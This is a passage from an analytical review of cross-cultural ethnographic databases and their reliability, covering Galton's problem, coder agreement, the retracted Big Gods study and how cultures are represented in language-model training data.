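Even if a list included every society, those societies might not be independent cases. Scholars first argued about this problem in 1889, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage and descent in 350 cultures to the Royal Anthropological Institute, an occasion described in *Does Mr. Galton Still Have a Problem?* (Eff, 2001). Some customs occurred together far more often than chance would predict, and Tylor took this as a sign that societies develop in a common sequence, from organisation around the mother's line to organisation around the father's. The statistician Francis Galton objected that some of the peoples might have got their customs from a common source and so be "duplicate copies of the same original" (published discussion, quoted in Bromham and Yaxley, 2023, *Neighbours and relatives*).

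Suppose that long ago one people insisted on virginity and required a groom to pay his bride's family. Over the centuries it split into six peoples, all of which kept both customs. A coded table now has six rows in which the two customs go together. If six unrelated peoples had each developed this combination, that would be decent evidence that one custom encourages the other. But here the combination arose only once, possibly by accident, and all six peoples inherited it. Borrowing has the same effect, as when several peoples adopt both customs from a powerful neighbour. An ordinary statistical test treats every row as independent evidence, so it greatly overstates how certain the link is.

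A made-up case shows how large the effect can be. Say that 186 societies fall into 31 groups of six related societies, and that on some variable the correlation between two members of the same group is 0.4. Societies in different groups are unrelated. The effective number of societies, meaning the number of unrelated ones that would carry as much information about the average, is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r) = 186 / (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 62,

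where n is the number of societies, m the size of each group and r the correlation within it.

The formula comes from adding up variances. If the variable has variance v, the total for six unrelated societies has variance 6v. If the societies are related, with a correlation of 0.4, each of the 15 pairs adds 2 × 0.4 × v. Together the pairs add 12v, which triples the variance to 18v. An average over all 186 societies is therefore as uncertain as an average over 62 unrelated ones. The effective number would be 186 if there were no correlation within groups, and 31 if the members of each group were identical.

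If 60 percent of the 186 societies permitted some practice and the societies were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 53 to 67 percent, and a researcher could conclude that most societies permit it. With an effective number of 62, the interval runs from about 48 to 72 percent, which no longer supports that conclusion.

### Choosing societies that are less related

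The older remedy is a balanced sample such as the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample. Murdock and White knew it would reduce the problem but not remove it. Of the 186 societies in their sample, 85 are the only ones from their language family or subfamily. The other 101 share a subfamily with at least one other society in the sample, including 13 in the subfamily that contains the Bantu languages.

Murdock and White also measured how much duplication remained. They arranged the 186 societies in a long zigzag across the map, placing each between the two it was nearest to and most resembled. Then they scored how much pairs of societies differed in language, economy, political organisation and rules of descent, from 0 (no difference) to 8 (the maximum). Random pairs would average 5.80. Adjacent pairs averaged 4.18, so they were clearly more alike than chance would make them. The 220 usable societies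 from the Human Relations Area Files had not been thinned out in this way, and their adjacent pairs averaged only 3.28.

The resemblance weakened with distance along the line. For language, it fell to the level expected by chance only between societies nine places apart. To remove all shared history, a researcher would have to keep only every ninth society. That leaves about 20, which Murdock and White considered too few for reliable correlations.

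Eff tested 1,700 of the variables that other researchers had since coded for the sample. He used Moran's I, a statistic that compares the values of every pair of societies and gives more weight to close pairs. It is positive when close societies tend to have similar values. About 44 percent of the variables clustered significantly by geographic distance and 43 percent by language. Chance alone would produce about 10 percent at the threshold he used. Eff and the anthropologist Malcolm Dow later found high levels of clustering in more than 1,150 variables when they also counted societies as close if they shared a religion or an ecological niche, according to Dow's *Network Autocorrelation Regression With Binary and Ordinal Dependent Variables* (2008).

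Eff's results by topic are more encouraging for research on moral norms. Nearly all the variables on subsistence and polygyny clustered, but of the 20 on sexual attitudes and practices, only 30 percent clustered by distance and 15 percent by language. Perhaps sexual norms change faster than ways of getting food, so related peoples soon differ. But variables with many missing entries or careless coding would also show little clustering, because noise hides resemblances between neighbours. Eff's percentages are consistent with both explanations.

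### Modelling ancestry and distance

The other remedy keeps the related societies and accounts for their relationships in the analysis. *Balanced and unbalanced ethnographic samples*, by an analyst who posts code online as petyaracz, does this for a moral rule about marrying cousins. The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod had argued that among a group of Bedouin who trace descent through men, marrying a first cousin benefits a woman because she stays with her father's family. If this held generally, societies with descent through men should allow such marriages more often. In the Atlas they seem to. People may marry any first cousin in 70 of the 447 societies with descent through men (16 percent), against 46 of the 589 others (8 percent). But once the model took account of each society's language family and region, descent made no detectable difference. Whole families and regions tend to share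 the same combination of descent and marriage rules.

The analyst repeated the simple comparison using only the societies in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample and again found no significant effect. He takes this as a sign that using the balanced sample achieves much the same thing as using the model. That inference seems weak, because the estimated effect was still more than half its original size, while the margin of error had doubled with so few societies. Family and region explained 43 percent of the variation in whether societies trace descent through men in the Atlas, compared with 26 percent in the balanced sample, which is better evidence of what balancing achieves.

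Bromham and Yaxley consider grouping by region too crude, because societies also cluster within regions. The Fijians and the Samoans, both in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, have far more in common with each other than either has with the Aleut. Bromham and Yaxley recommend models that use the actual closeness of every pair of societies, measured on the map and on a family tree of languages. The model allows close societies to resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, and estimates the strength of that resemblance from the data. It then estimates whether, say, climate helps to predict a custom. If the data show no clustering, the extra terms shrink to zero and the result matches that of an ordinary analysis, so nobody has to decide beforehand whether Galton's problem applies. Dow (2007), in *Galton's Problem as Multiple Network Autocorrelation Effects*, likewise argues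 for modelling several routes of transmission at once, since many customs spread through both ancestry and borrowing.

Some well-known findings fail when tested this way. Linguists had proposed that dry air makes it harder to control vocal pitch, which would explain why languages that use pitch to distinguish words are more common in humid places. Bromham and Yaxley found this correlation across 527 languages (p = 0.001), but it disappeared once their model included the distances between the languages. Tonal languages cluster in Africa and in East and South-East Asia, where many of them are related and much of the land happens to be humid. Humidity also correlates with whether a language has a passive voice, though nobody has suggested a cause. Similarly, cooks use more spices in hot countries, supposedly because spices kill germs, but the cooking of neighbouring and related peoples predicts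 the amount of spice just as well as temperature does.

Correcting for shared history can also strengthen a correlation. Murdock and White found that societies with agriculture were more likely to have political organisation above the village level, with a correlation of 0.46. In notes added in 2002, White reports an average correlation of 0.53 in subsamples of societies far apart in the line, apparently because these subsamples contained fewer duplicates.

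Bromham and Yaxley add that losing the correlation after the correction doesn't disprove the hypothesis. Dry air may still affect speech, but the geographic distribution of languages is no longer evidence that it does. The correction can also remove a real effect. If herding makes people value revenge, and herders live near other herders because the land suits herding, then a model that attributes similarities between neighbours to proximity will attribute little to herding. Researchers would then need other evidence, such as records of whether peoples' views on revenge changed after they took up herding.

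## How far the coded entries can be trusted

Choosing societies carefully and allowing for their shared ancestry won't help if the entries are wrong. Watts and colleagues explain that errors can enter at every stage from fieldwork to the finished table, and some anthropologists have long thought these errors make the data unusable. Edmund Leach wrote of "tabulated nonsense" in 1964. In *Tabulated nonsense?*, Bahrami-Rad, Becker and Henrich (2021) pointed out that over twenty articles in economics alone relied on the Atlas, although nobody had systematically tested whether its entries were right.

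### What the observer could find out

An ethnographer asking what people in a village thought of sex before marriage in 1930 would probably be a man and probably European, as most of the Atlas's observers were, and few other outsiders would ever describe the same people. He might lodge with the headman and talk mainly to older men, who might tell him that a girl must be a virgin when she marries. That may well be the rule, but fathers have an obvious reason not to tell a visitor how often their daughters break it, and he may never get to ask the daughters.

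He then writes that girls are expected to remain virgins until marriage. A coder who reads this sentence thirty years later can't tell whether he was reporting a rule, what most girls did, or what the headman wanted him to think. This is a problem for the Atlas's column on premarital sex because its categories mix rules with reactions to breaking them. A coder could choose "insistence on virginity" from the stated rule alone, but could choose "prohibited but weakly censured" only if the ethnographer had found out what happened to girls who broke the rule. A society could therefore look stricter because its ethnographer asked fewer questions.

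The obvious way to check a coded entry is to compare it with a second observer's account. Two observers gave contradictory answers about Navajo gifts, and with only one of them the record would show a single answer and no sign of doubt. Solís Arce (2025), in *Ethnographic Perspectives*, describes a new dataset that combines eHRAF with journal articles and a large digital library, because existing datasets draw on too narrow a range of sources.

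### One date and one answer

Most coded tables describe each society at a single moment, which anthropologists call the "ethnographic present". In *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2021) object that for many entries this moment is either the time of first contact, known from dated summaries, or a period of colonial rule. Suppose a colonial government had banned feuding twenty years before an ethnographer arrived. Old men might tell him that a killing must be avenged, while younger men might say that they had always taken their disputes to a magistrate. The table could record only one of these answers, even though each would be accurate for a different period.

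Each entry also records only one answer for everyone alive at the time, and it isn't always clear which people that includes. Slingerland, Monroe and Muthukrishna (2023), in *The Database of Religious History (DRH)*, repeat an example from Watts and colleagues in which an entry for a society in Sumatra could describe a district of several villages, the Toba Batak, all the Batak peoples or the whole island. The Atlas uses the Toba Batak, and nobody has explained why.

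The Database of Religious History, which Slingerland directs, instead has scholars of religion answer questions about particular groups, temples and texts. Several scholars can cover the same subject and disagree. They can also answer that their field doesn't know, or that they personally don't. Coverage is patchy and grows slowly because the project depends largely on volunteers. By February 2023 the database had 1,000 entries.

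Slingerland and colleagues compare the two approaches for Vietnam. The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample includes two peoples there, the Vietnamese of the 1930s and the Rade of the 1960s, and shows no high god for either. The database built by Slingerland's team has 34 entries that overlap with the country, dating from 700 BCE to the present, and many include a supreme god. The researchers think this difference should make analysts nervous about the older codes. It justifies a little caution, but many of the 34 entries concern other periods or texts from China, and the definitions differ. The Atlas counts a high god only if he created the world, whereas the newer database counts a being who is more important and powerful than any other. The same Buddhist village could therefore be correctly coded "no" in one and "yes" in the other.

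### How often two coders agree

A coder can learn from almost any description whether a society grew maize, but deciding whether its god cared about human morals can take a specialist's knowledge, and the coder is often a student. *Data Collection Methodology* describes a project in which twelve undergraduates code 412 African societies from the Atlas. The project pairs each student with one of the opposite gender, to limit the effect of men and women reading the same passage differently.

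Researchers measure inter-coder reliability by having two people code the same texts independently. Raw agreement flatters the coders when nearly every society gets the same answer. Cohen's kappa, which Curry and colleagues reported for their seven values, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the coders would agree if each kept their totals of yes and no answers but assigned them at random. The table shows two invented cases, each with 100 societies.

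| | Is vengeance legitimate? | Are people loyal to their community? |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 45 | 90 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both say no | 45 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

For vengeance, each coder says yes to half the societies, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. For loyalty, each says yes to 95 societies, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. The coders agreed slightly less often than that, so kappa is just below zero, and they never both said no to the same society. This doesn't prove that they were careless, because when almost every society is coded yes, a few disagreements are enough to make kappa very low.

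A high kappa can also be misleading, because it doesn't detect mistakes that both coders make. If an ethnographer recorded a headman's boast as fact, two careful coders will code it the same way.

### Gods and missing entries

Sometimes the sources contain nothing on a subject, and the analyst has to decide what the gap means. The best-known dispute over this concerns moralising gods, who punish people for treating each other badly. According to the Big Gods hypothesis, belief in such gods makes strangers more cooperative and so helped societies grow. In March 2019 the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues argued in *Nature* that the growth came first. Using Seshat's century-by-century records, they found that moralising gods appeared only after societies had reached about a million people. In twelve regions with records from before and after these gods first appeared, social complexity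 (a score combining population, territory, hierarchy and infrastructure) grew faster in the seven centuries before than in the seven after.

Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, examined the data behind the *Nature* paper. In most regions, the entries were "unknown" for centuries and then "present". Of the 801 entries, 490 (61 percent) were "unknown" or "suspected unknown". The analysis code changed all 490 to "absent", which the *Nature* paper did not mention. After this change, whether an entry had been missing correlated at 0.97 with whether it was coded "absent", which implies that Seshat had recorded only about a dozen real absences. Only one of these came before moralizing gods first appeared in the same region.

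The gaps were also far from random. Whitehouse's team had defined moralising gods in a way that required written evidence, so a people without writing could hardly be recorded as having them until literate outsiders arrived. Polynesian ethnography suggests that Hawaiians believed in supernatural punishment for moral wrongs well before Europeans came, but the dataset records their moralising gods only from the time Europeans arrived and wrote about them. In six of the twelve regions, the first recorded moralising gods came with conquerors or missionaries. Conquest also raised the complexity score, because Seshat listed the whole empire's population as that of the conquered region. The population figures for the Deccan in India and two other regions jump from a few thousand to around 20 million within a century.

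When Beheim and colleagues dropped the unknown entries, or filled them in by standard statistical methods, moralising gods became likely even in the simplest societies. Their model estimated that the gods probably emerged about 960 years before they were first recorded, with a standard error of 210 years. Moving each first appearance back by one century, the smallest step in the data, was enough to reverse the before-and-after comparison. When they removed the six regions with conquerors or missionaries, growth before and after the gods appeared did not differ clearly in the remaining six. In those regions, most of the growth came after the gods only if their first appearances were moved back by three centuries.

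This is strong evidence that the original finding depended on how the analysts treated the gaps, but much weaker evidence that belief in the gods came first. Without the unknowns, nearly all the remaining entries are coded "present", so a model fitted to them will predict the belief almost everywhere. Ancient writers were presumably also more likely to mention a god who punished thieves than to say they had never heard of one. If so, leaving out the centuries with no evidence exaggerates how common the belief was.

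Historians found fault with the filled entries too. *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, by Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues, compared Seshat's codes on religion and ritual for twelve early states in China's Yellow River valley with codes that specialists had written or checked for the Database of Religious History. Fewer than a third matched. Some mismatch is unsurprising, because the critics run the other database and the two databases' questions aren't identical, but the specific problems they report are damaging. Across 22 successive states in the valley, 110 entries rested on only 16 separate observations, because research assistants had copied earlier entries forward. One specialist's remark about rituals held 60 days apart referred to the Shang dynasty, but Seshat used it as part of the evidence for every later state up to 1643 CE.

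In most cases, a single assistant coded each Seshat variable from a single source, so no kappa can be calculated. The only recorded absence before a first appearance seems to be the late Shang entry. It followed the historian Robert Eno, but two other specialists, David Keightley and Lothar von Falkenhausen, had contradicted his view in their own entries for the Database of Religious History.

Whitehouse's team retracted the paper in 2021. They accepted that they should have entered "absent" or "inferred absent" in parts of the dataset, instead of leaving "unknown" and converting it during the analysis. They didn't accept that their conclusion was wrong, and they rechecked the entries with specialists. *Big Gods and big science* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) gives the Paris Basin between 3200 and 27 BCE as an example. The reviewers inferred that morality between people was not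 the main concern of religion there, since it wasn't in any known European polytheism before Christianity. But they also inferred some supernatural punishment, because oath formulas in many Indo-European languages suggest an old belief that it struck oath-breakers. Where they had too little evidence, as with the Mande of the inland Niger Delta, they left the entry as "unknown".

Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues (2022) reported in *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* that the largest increases in social complexity still came before Big Gods in the corrected data. Turchin and colleagues (2021) had replaced the single yes-or-no variable with more detailed measures of supernatural punishment. They concluded that warfare and the resources to support it, especially farming, had driven both social complexity and moralising religion, and that neither had directly caused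 the other. In *Big Gods and Big Societies*, Turchin called this "a decisive rejection" of the Big Gods theory. Larson, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024), replying to later critics in *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward*, also said that their tests did not support the theory.

Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023) consider the question unresolved in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*. They complained that most of the missing values had been relabelled as inferred absences, with no basis in the record. Turchin and colleagues reply that they published more than 400 pages of narratives and reasons. This is a real improvement, since anyone can now read the argument for an entry and dispute it. But they argue that belief in punishing gods can't have caused societies to grow because the growth came first, and that argument works only if the dates for the belief are right. An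 entry about religion near Paris in 3000 BCE is still a guess, however well argued, so "unresolved" seems the fairer verdict.

The dispute is partly about how much moralising is enough to count. The reviewers looked at 33 older religions that had each developed within a single culture. They found no moralising punishment or reward in nine, a limited amount in 16 and a high degree in two. The other six had no usable verdict. Of the 27 with a verdict, 18 had at least some, so "absent" is a poor default guess even on the corrected data.

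In *Gods are watching and so what?*, Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues (2023) also cite interviews and surveys of ethnographies which indicate that beliefs in supernatural punishment for moral wrongs are common in small-scale societies. They attribute the databases' contrary picture partly to missing entries and partly to outdated categories. The Atlas, for example, records only beliefs about a high god, so a people who believed that their ancestors' spirits punished theft would count as having no moral god. A language model that correctly described this belief would be marked wrong when tested against the Atlas.

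### Checking the Atlas against living descendants

Nobody can go back and interview the villagers of 1930, but researchers can ask their descendants. Bahrami-Rad and colleagues used the Demographic and Health Surveys, large household surveys of women in developing countries. They matched 791,086 respondents in 43 countries, interviewed between 1986 and 2016, to 317 Atlas societies on the basis of language. They then looked for every survey measure with a counterpart in the Atlas or the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, and found twelve. For most of them they estimated

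woman's answer = constant + β × historical entry + country effect.

The country effect restricts the comparison to women in the same country whose ancestors had different customs, so national differences in law or wealth can't produce the link. If the historical entries were nonsense, β should be about zero.

| What the women reported | Societies | Difference for an entry one standard deviation higher |
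|---|---|---|
| Living with the husband's family | 310 | +0.8 percentage points (average 7%) |
| Living with the wife's family | 310 | +0.2 points (average 5%) |
| Polygynous marriage | 272 | +2.1 points (average 29%) |
| Owning animals | 240 | +4.2 points (average 58%) |
| Owning farmland | 236 | +0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero (average 62%) |
| Length of sexual abstinence after a birth | 85 | +0.12 standard deviations |
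| Length of breastfeeding | 40 | +0.003 standard deviations, not distinguishable from zero |
| Thinking virginity important | 24 | +0.8 points (average 93%) |
| Preferring sons | 19 | +0.04 standard deviations |
| Violence from a partner | 16 | +4.4 points if the old entry has wife-beating as common (average 27%) |
| Age gap between husband and wife | 14 | +0.12 standard deviations |

The twelfth measure was location, and half of the women lived within 168 kilometres of the centre of their ancestral homeland. Nine of the eleven links in the table are positive and statistically significant, even after decades of schooling, migration and religious conversion, so the Atlas clearly contains some real information. Bahrami-Rad and colleagues suggest that the farming result may reflect changes in agriculture, or a survey question that covered only one part of it. For breastfeeding, they wonder whether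 male ethnographers could have known when mothers weaned their children.

Most of the links are small, however. Bahrami-Rad and colleagues treat them as a lower bound on how informative the entries are, because customs have changed since the ethnographers' visits and change weakens the link. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many entries are wrong. If random values replaced 30 percent of the entries, β would shrink by about 30 percent and stay positive. The 2.1 points for polygyny could therefore be a 3-point link weakened by that much error, or the entries could all be correct and the descendants of the people described could live differently.

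The check supports the coded entries most strongly for marriage, residence and herding. These results draw on at least 240 societies and on comparisons within countries, and they concern things a visitor could see: how many wives a man had, where the couple lived, and whether there were cattle. For preferring sons, partner violence and the age gap, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues had at most 19 societies and too little variation within countries to control for country, so differences between countries could explain some of the link. The entry on wife-beating also records how common it was, not whether people thought it wrong. None of the twelve measures concerns vengeance, punishment for accidents, or gods.

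Bahrami-Rad and colleagues stress that the links also hold for more private matters, such as abstinence after a birth. The Atlas entry records how long the taboo on sex lasted, which no visitor could learn by observation, and it predicts what women in 85 societies reported generations later. So at least some ethnographers got truthful answers about sexual rules.

Virginity is the only measure that matches a moral entry directly, but the comparison was unlikely to detect much of a relationship. About 93 percent of the women thought virginity important, which left hardly any variation for the old entries to predict, and the comparison covered only 24 societies. When Bahrami-Rad and colleagues also allowed for similarities among women in the same country, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 1.9 points, which includes zero. This comparison therefore can't establish whether the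 Atlas's column on premarital sex is as accurate as its column on polygyny.

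## Which cultures appear in the training text

What a language model learns about a society depends on who wrote about it and how much of that writing the model's developers collected. If an ethnography contains a mistake, a coder may carry it into the Atlas, and a model may learn it from the ethnography or from later writers who relied on it. The model's answer could then match the Atlas even though both are wrong.

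### Three routes into a model

Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, mostly from web pages. They then post-train it on much smaller sets of examples chosen to make it useful and safe.

Some of the pretraining text comes from a society's own members. They rarely list their norms, but their advice columns, sermons and forum arguments show what they criticise, excuse and take for granted. However, the people who write do not represent the whole society. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents 118 million state media articles taken from FineWeb, a family of web collections that developers use for pretraining. In a country with few other publishers, much of the local text may reflect the government's idea of good conduct.

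Other pretraining text about a culture comes from outsiders. Nearly everything a model could learn about the !Kung San as hunter-gatherers goes back to a few anthropologists, through their books or through encyclopedias and travel sites that repeat them. Outsiders' accounts matter most for societies with little writing of their own, because the corpus contains almost nothing that could correct a mistake. There may be no text to contradict a false claim about the !Kung, whereas French people have written a vast number of pages that could contradict one about French weddings.

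Developers can also teach norms in post-training by showing the model good answers to sample questions or rewarding the answers that raters prefer. If raters like replies that treat premarital sex as a personal matter, the model will tend to reply that way by default.

### How much text each language and country supplies

The amount of training text varies widely between languages. For mC4, a multilingual web collection, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, which tens of millions of people speak. The Javanese figure looks too low, since it equals about five novels. But even if the true number were a thousand times higher, mC4 would contain 4,500 times as much English as Javanese.

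The amount of text also varies among countries that share a language. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) counts 48.8 billion tokens of Spanish text for Spain, 10.8 billion for Mexico, 278 million for Guatemala and 20 million for Equatorial Guinea. That is roughly 1,000 tokens per inhabitant in Spain, 80 in Mexico and 15 in Guatemala. Spain accounts for just over half of the total, though only about a tenth of Spanish speakers live there.

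### Looking for culture in the data

These counts cover all text, including spare-parts catalogues. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, looked for cultural content specifically. They had a language model, Command-A, label 5.6 million texts from ten datasets. It gave each text one cultural label:

- knowledge, such as facts about foods and holidays;
- preference, meaning shared moral, social or political attitudes;
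- dynamics, or how people behave in a situation, such as which gift suits an Egyptian wedding;
- bias, meaning stereotypes;
- general, for looser references such as a price in rupees;
- none.

It also named a country or region if the text depended on one. The table shows one dataset from each stage of training.

| Training stage | Texts labelled | Some cultural content | Mathematics, as a share of the texts | Cultural content within humanities and arts |
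|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 860,000 | 65% | 0.1% | 88% |
| Following instructions | 1,510,000 | 12% | 42% | 49% |
| Learning which answers people prefer | 62,000 | 18% | 4% | 36% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% | 89% | 26% |

The share of cultural content rises from 12 to 18 percent between the second and third stages, although Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline. The large drop after pretraining is partly due to a shift toward mathematics and code, which developers want models to be good at. This shift can't fully explain the drop, because cultural content also becomes rarer within the humanities.

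The method probably exaggerates the drop. Command-A labelled whole documents from the pretraining data but only the prompts from the later datasets, and a long web page is more likely to mention a festival or a currency than a one-line question is. The labels are also rough. Agreement among three human annotators on the cultural labels ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 across languages, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa. Command-A's agreement with their majority label ranged from 0.11 to 0.61. It was much better at detecting whether a text was tied to a place, scoring at least 0.85 in every language except Korean, so the results on places are more reliable.

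In both the pretraining and the instruction data, a few places account for a disproportionate share of the cultural texts, while many others rarely appear. The top 50 places in the pretraining sample are nearly all in Asia and Europe, with only one each in Africa, North America and South America. Texts within a single language are also concentrated on a few places. Of the Portuguese-language cultural texts linked to a place, 74 percent concern Brazil, 11 percent Portugal and 1 percent the United States, which ranks third. Of those in Amharic, 73 percent concern Ethiopia and 2.4 percent neighbouring Eritrea, slightly less than the share for Turkey.

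India comes first in both datasets, ahead of the United States and every country in Europe, which suggests that Western text doesn't simply crowd out everything else. But the pretraining result depends heavily on the sampling. Sahu and colleagues took 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each other language. India has many written languages, each of which could add 10,000 documents, while Spain and nearly all of Spanish-speaking America shared a single batch of 10,000. English would make up far more of a sample that matched the real volume of web text, and within the English texts the United States leads India by 18 percent to 8. The United States also leads in all four collections of image captions that *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) examined, with between 14 and 21 percent of the captions that could be matched to a country.

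Sahu and colleagues sampled the instruction data evenly, so sampling by language can't explain India's lead in it. India may simply come up often because it has over a sixth of the world's people. But a high count for India is weak evidence of how well the data covers any one Indian people. The Atlas has 25 societies there, and prompts about Diwali, however many, would add nothing about the marriage rules of most of them.

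Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how much a model forgets when its later training contains less about culture. They tested whether a small model could make better use of the cultural content that remains. They trained two copies on the same 3.1 million examples, labelling one copy's examples by place, type of culture and other features. The labels raised accuracy from 65 to 73 percent on NormAd, a test of whether people in a given country would find some behaviour acceptable, but lowered it by a point on a test of everyday cultural facts. The gain on NormAd is fragile, because the copy with labels did about four points worse when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

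Most of the cultural content at every stage is facts and loose references. Attitudes and behaviour, the categories closest to moral norms, are a minority, so even the 65 percent in pretraining is mostly about things like food and holidays.

### Tracing answers back to documents

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) investigated which training texts a model draws on when it answers, something that counting texts doesn't show. They used OLMo-7B, whose pretraining text, Dolma, is public and searchable. For each of 110 cultures, they asked the model to complete a sentence such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" and a similar one about clothing. They collected 300 completions per culture on each topic and extracted the foods and garments.

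They then tested whether the model had memorised each link, such as the one between Japan and miso soup. For each item, they searched Dolma for every document that mentioned it. A document counted as evidence for a culture if the item and the culture's name appeared close enough together for the model to process both at once, and if the document named that culture at least as often as all other cultures combined. (They accepted a somewhat lower share if the two names were within two sentences of each other.) The score for the culture was

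documents that link the item to the culture ÷ all documents that mention the item.

Li and colleagues classed the link between an item and a culture as memorised if the culture's score was 2.6 standard deviations above the average for the cultures for which the model had produced the item. Biryani met this threshold for India, but roast turkey did not meet it for any culture. They classed an item as generic, as with T-shirts and chicken, if the model produced it for at least half of the 110 cultures and the documents tied it to none of them.

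By this measure, the model had memorised 46 percent of the different foods and 26 percent of the garments for at least one culture. But memorised items made up only 4 percent of its answers about food and under 1 percent of those about clothing, while generic items made up 79 percent and 91 percent respectively.

Cultures named in more training documents had more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The model had no memorised garments for 65 of the 110 cultures. Memorised items made up 42 percent of the food answers for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad. The model also filled gaps with items from better-known cultures, such as kimonos for Koreans. Items from frequently mentioned cultures tended to appear in answers about other cultures, and, at least for food, answers about rarely mentioned cultures tended to include items from elsewhere.

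This evidence is about food and clothing rather than morals, and OLMo-7B is small and old by the standards of late 2026. But if a model treats moral norms in the same way, its errors would be harder to notice. A generic answer such as "they respect their elders" is true of most societies. An answer borrowed from a neighbouring or related people would often be right too, because such peoples tend to have similar customs. A model could therefore correctly describe a people's views on vengeance without having learned anything about that people.

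Norms are also harder to trace than kimonos, because a norm has no single name to search for. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to OLMo-2-32B, a newer and larger model of the same family, then searched its training data for passages that shared wording with its answers. In English, only about 3 percent of the tokens in the answers fell within word-for-word matches, and the share was almost the same for correct and incorrect judgments. So the model was mostly not copying moral verdicts from particular pages.

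Of the documents that matched the English answers, 96.4 percent came from pretraining and 2.8 percent from post-training. Post-training could still be important despite its small share. It involves far less text, and it can change which answer a model prefers without supplying the wording. Farid and colleagues stress that a match doesn't show that a document caused a judgment.

Most matching documents were in the same language as the answer. For answers in Arabic and Hindi, however, the ten most frequently matched web pages were mainly in English. A model's answer to a moral question in Hindi may therefore be partly based on English text.

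### What a count of mentions can show

Language models don't always handle a name better when it appears more often in training text. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, tested models in Arabic and English on more than 58,000 names of foods, places, people and other things from Arab and Western cultures. One task was to pick out the name in a short passage. In Arabic, the models did poorly with some kinds of names that appear fewer than ten times in mC4, but their accuracy also dropped for names that appear more than a million times. They did best with names that appear roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times.

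Many of the most common Arabic names are also ordinary words. *Makloube*, a rice dish, also means "flipped", while Western names written in Arabic script usually have no second meaning. Llama-3.3-70B found 96 percent of Western place names and 81 percent of Arab ones in Arabic passages, but nearly all of both when the same passages were in English. Ambiguous words therefore partly explain the apparent preference for the West in these results.

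Counting mentions of peoples has the same problem, because some of their names have other meanings. The Atlas includes the Crow and the Fox of North America, and a search for either name would return mostly text about animals.

Even an accurate count shows only how often the text mentions a people, not how it describes their morals. A thousand news stories about blood feuds in Albania could all be by foreigners who condemn the feuds, or all by Albanians who condemn them. The amount of text from a country also doesn't determine whose opinions a model's default answers resemble. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 matched survey answers from Mongolia and Slovakia surprisingly well, and those from China less well. Counts are most informative when they are close to zero. If hardly any documents mention a people,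 a model's detailed account of their marriage rules is probably a guess.

No published study appears to have measured how much ethnographic writing the training text contains, which would be the most useful number for small societies. The nearest figure comes from *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025), which describes about a million scanned volumes from Harvard's library that were prepared for AI training. A program sorted the volumes by subject and put 25,386 (2.4 percent) under "Geography. Anthropology. Recreation". If these are of average length, they hold about 6 billion tokens, equal to 0.02 percent of the size of a 24-trillion-token web collection.

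That figure is a poor estimate of the ethnographic share. The class also covers atlases and sports, and libraries usually shelve books about Native Americans under American history. About 61 percent of the whole collection dates from 1820 to 1920, and Cargnelutti and colleagues warn of racism and colonial attitudes in the old texts. Most of the Atlas describes societies as they were between 1900 and 1950, so many of the relevant ethnographies are still in copyright. The out-of-copyright books and newspapers in *Common Corpus* (2025), another large collection of training text, are almost entirely in European languages. The main exception it lists is Māori, which appears in newspapers that also contain English.

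*Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) notes that the indexed texts in eHRAF World Cultures require an institutional licence. Web crawlers have therefore presumably not collected the texts from there. Models may still have learned from scans and summaries of the same books, which would affect how fair a test based on those books is.

A first estimate should be fairly easy to get. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labels 23.6 billion web documents by subject, using a system modelled on the Dewey classification that libraries use. Dewey has a class for customs, etiquette and folklore, so a researcher could count the documents with the matching label and read a sample to see how many are ethnographic and which peoples they describe.

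## Whose values a model expresses when no society is named

Researchers can't tell from a count of documents which moral positions a model takes by default, so they give the model survey questions. Most use the World Values Survey, which covers religion, family, politics and morals in large national samples. Respondents rate, for example, how justifiable homosexuality is from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Researchers ask a model the same question without naming a society. Because its answers vary, they usually repeat the question many times or word it in several ways. They then compare the model's answers with those people gave in each country.

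### Measuring the distance to a country

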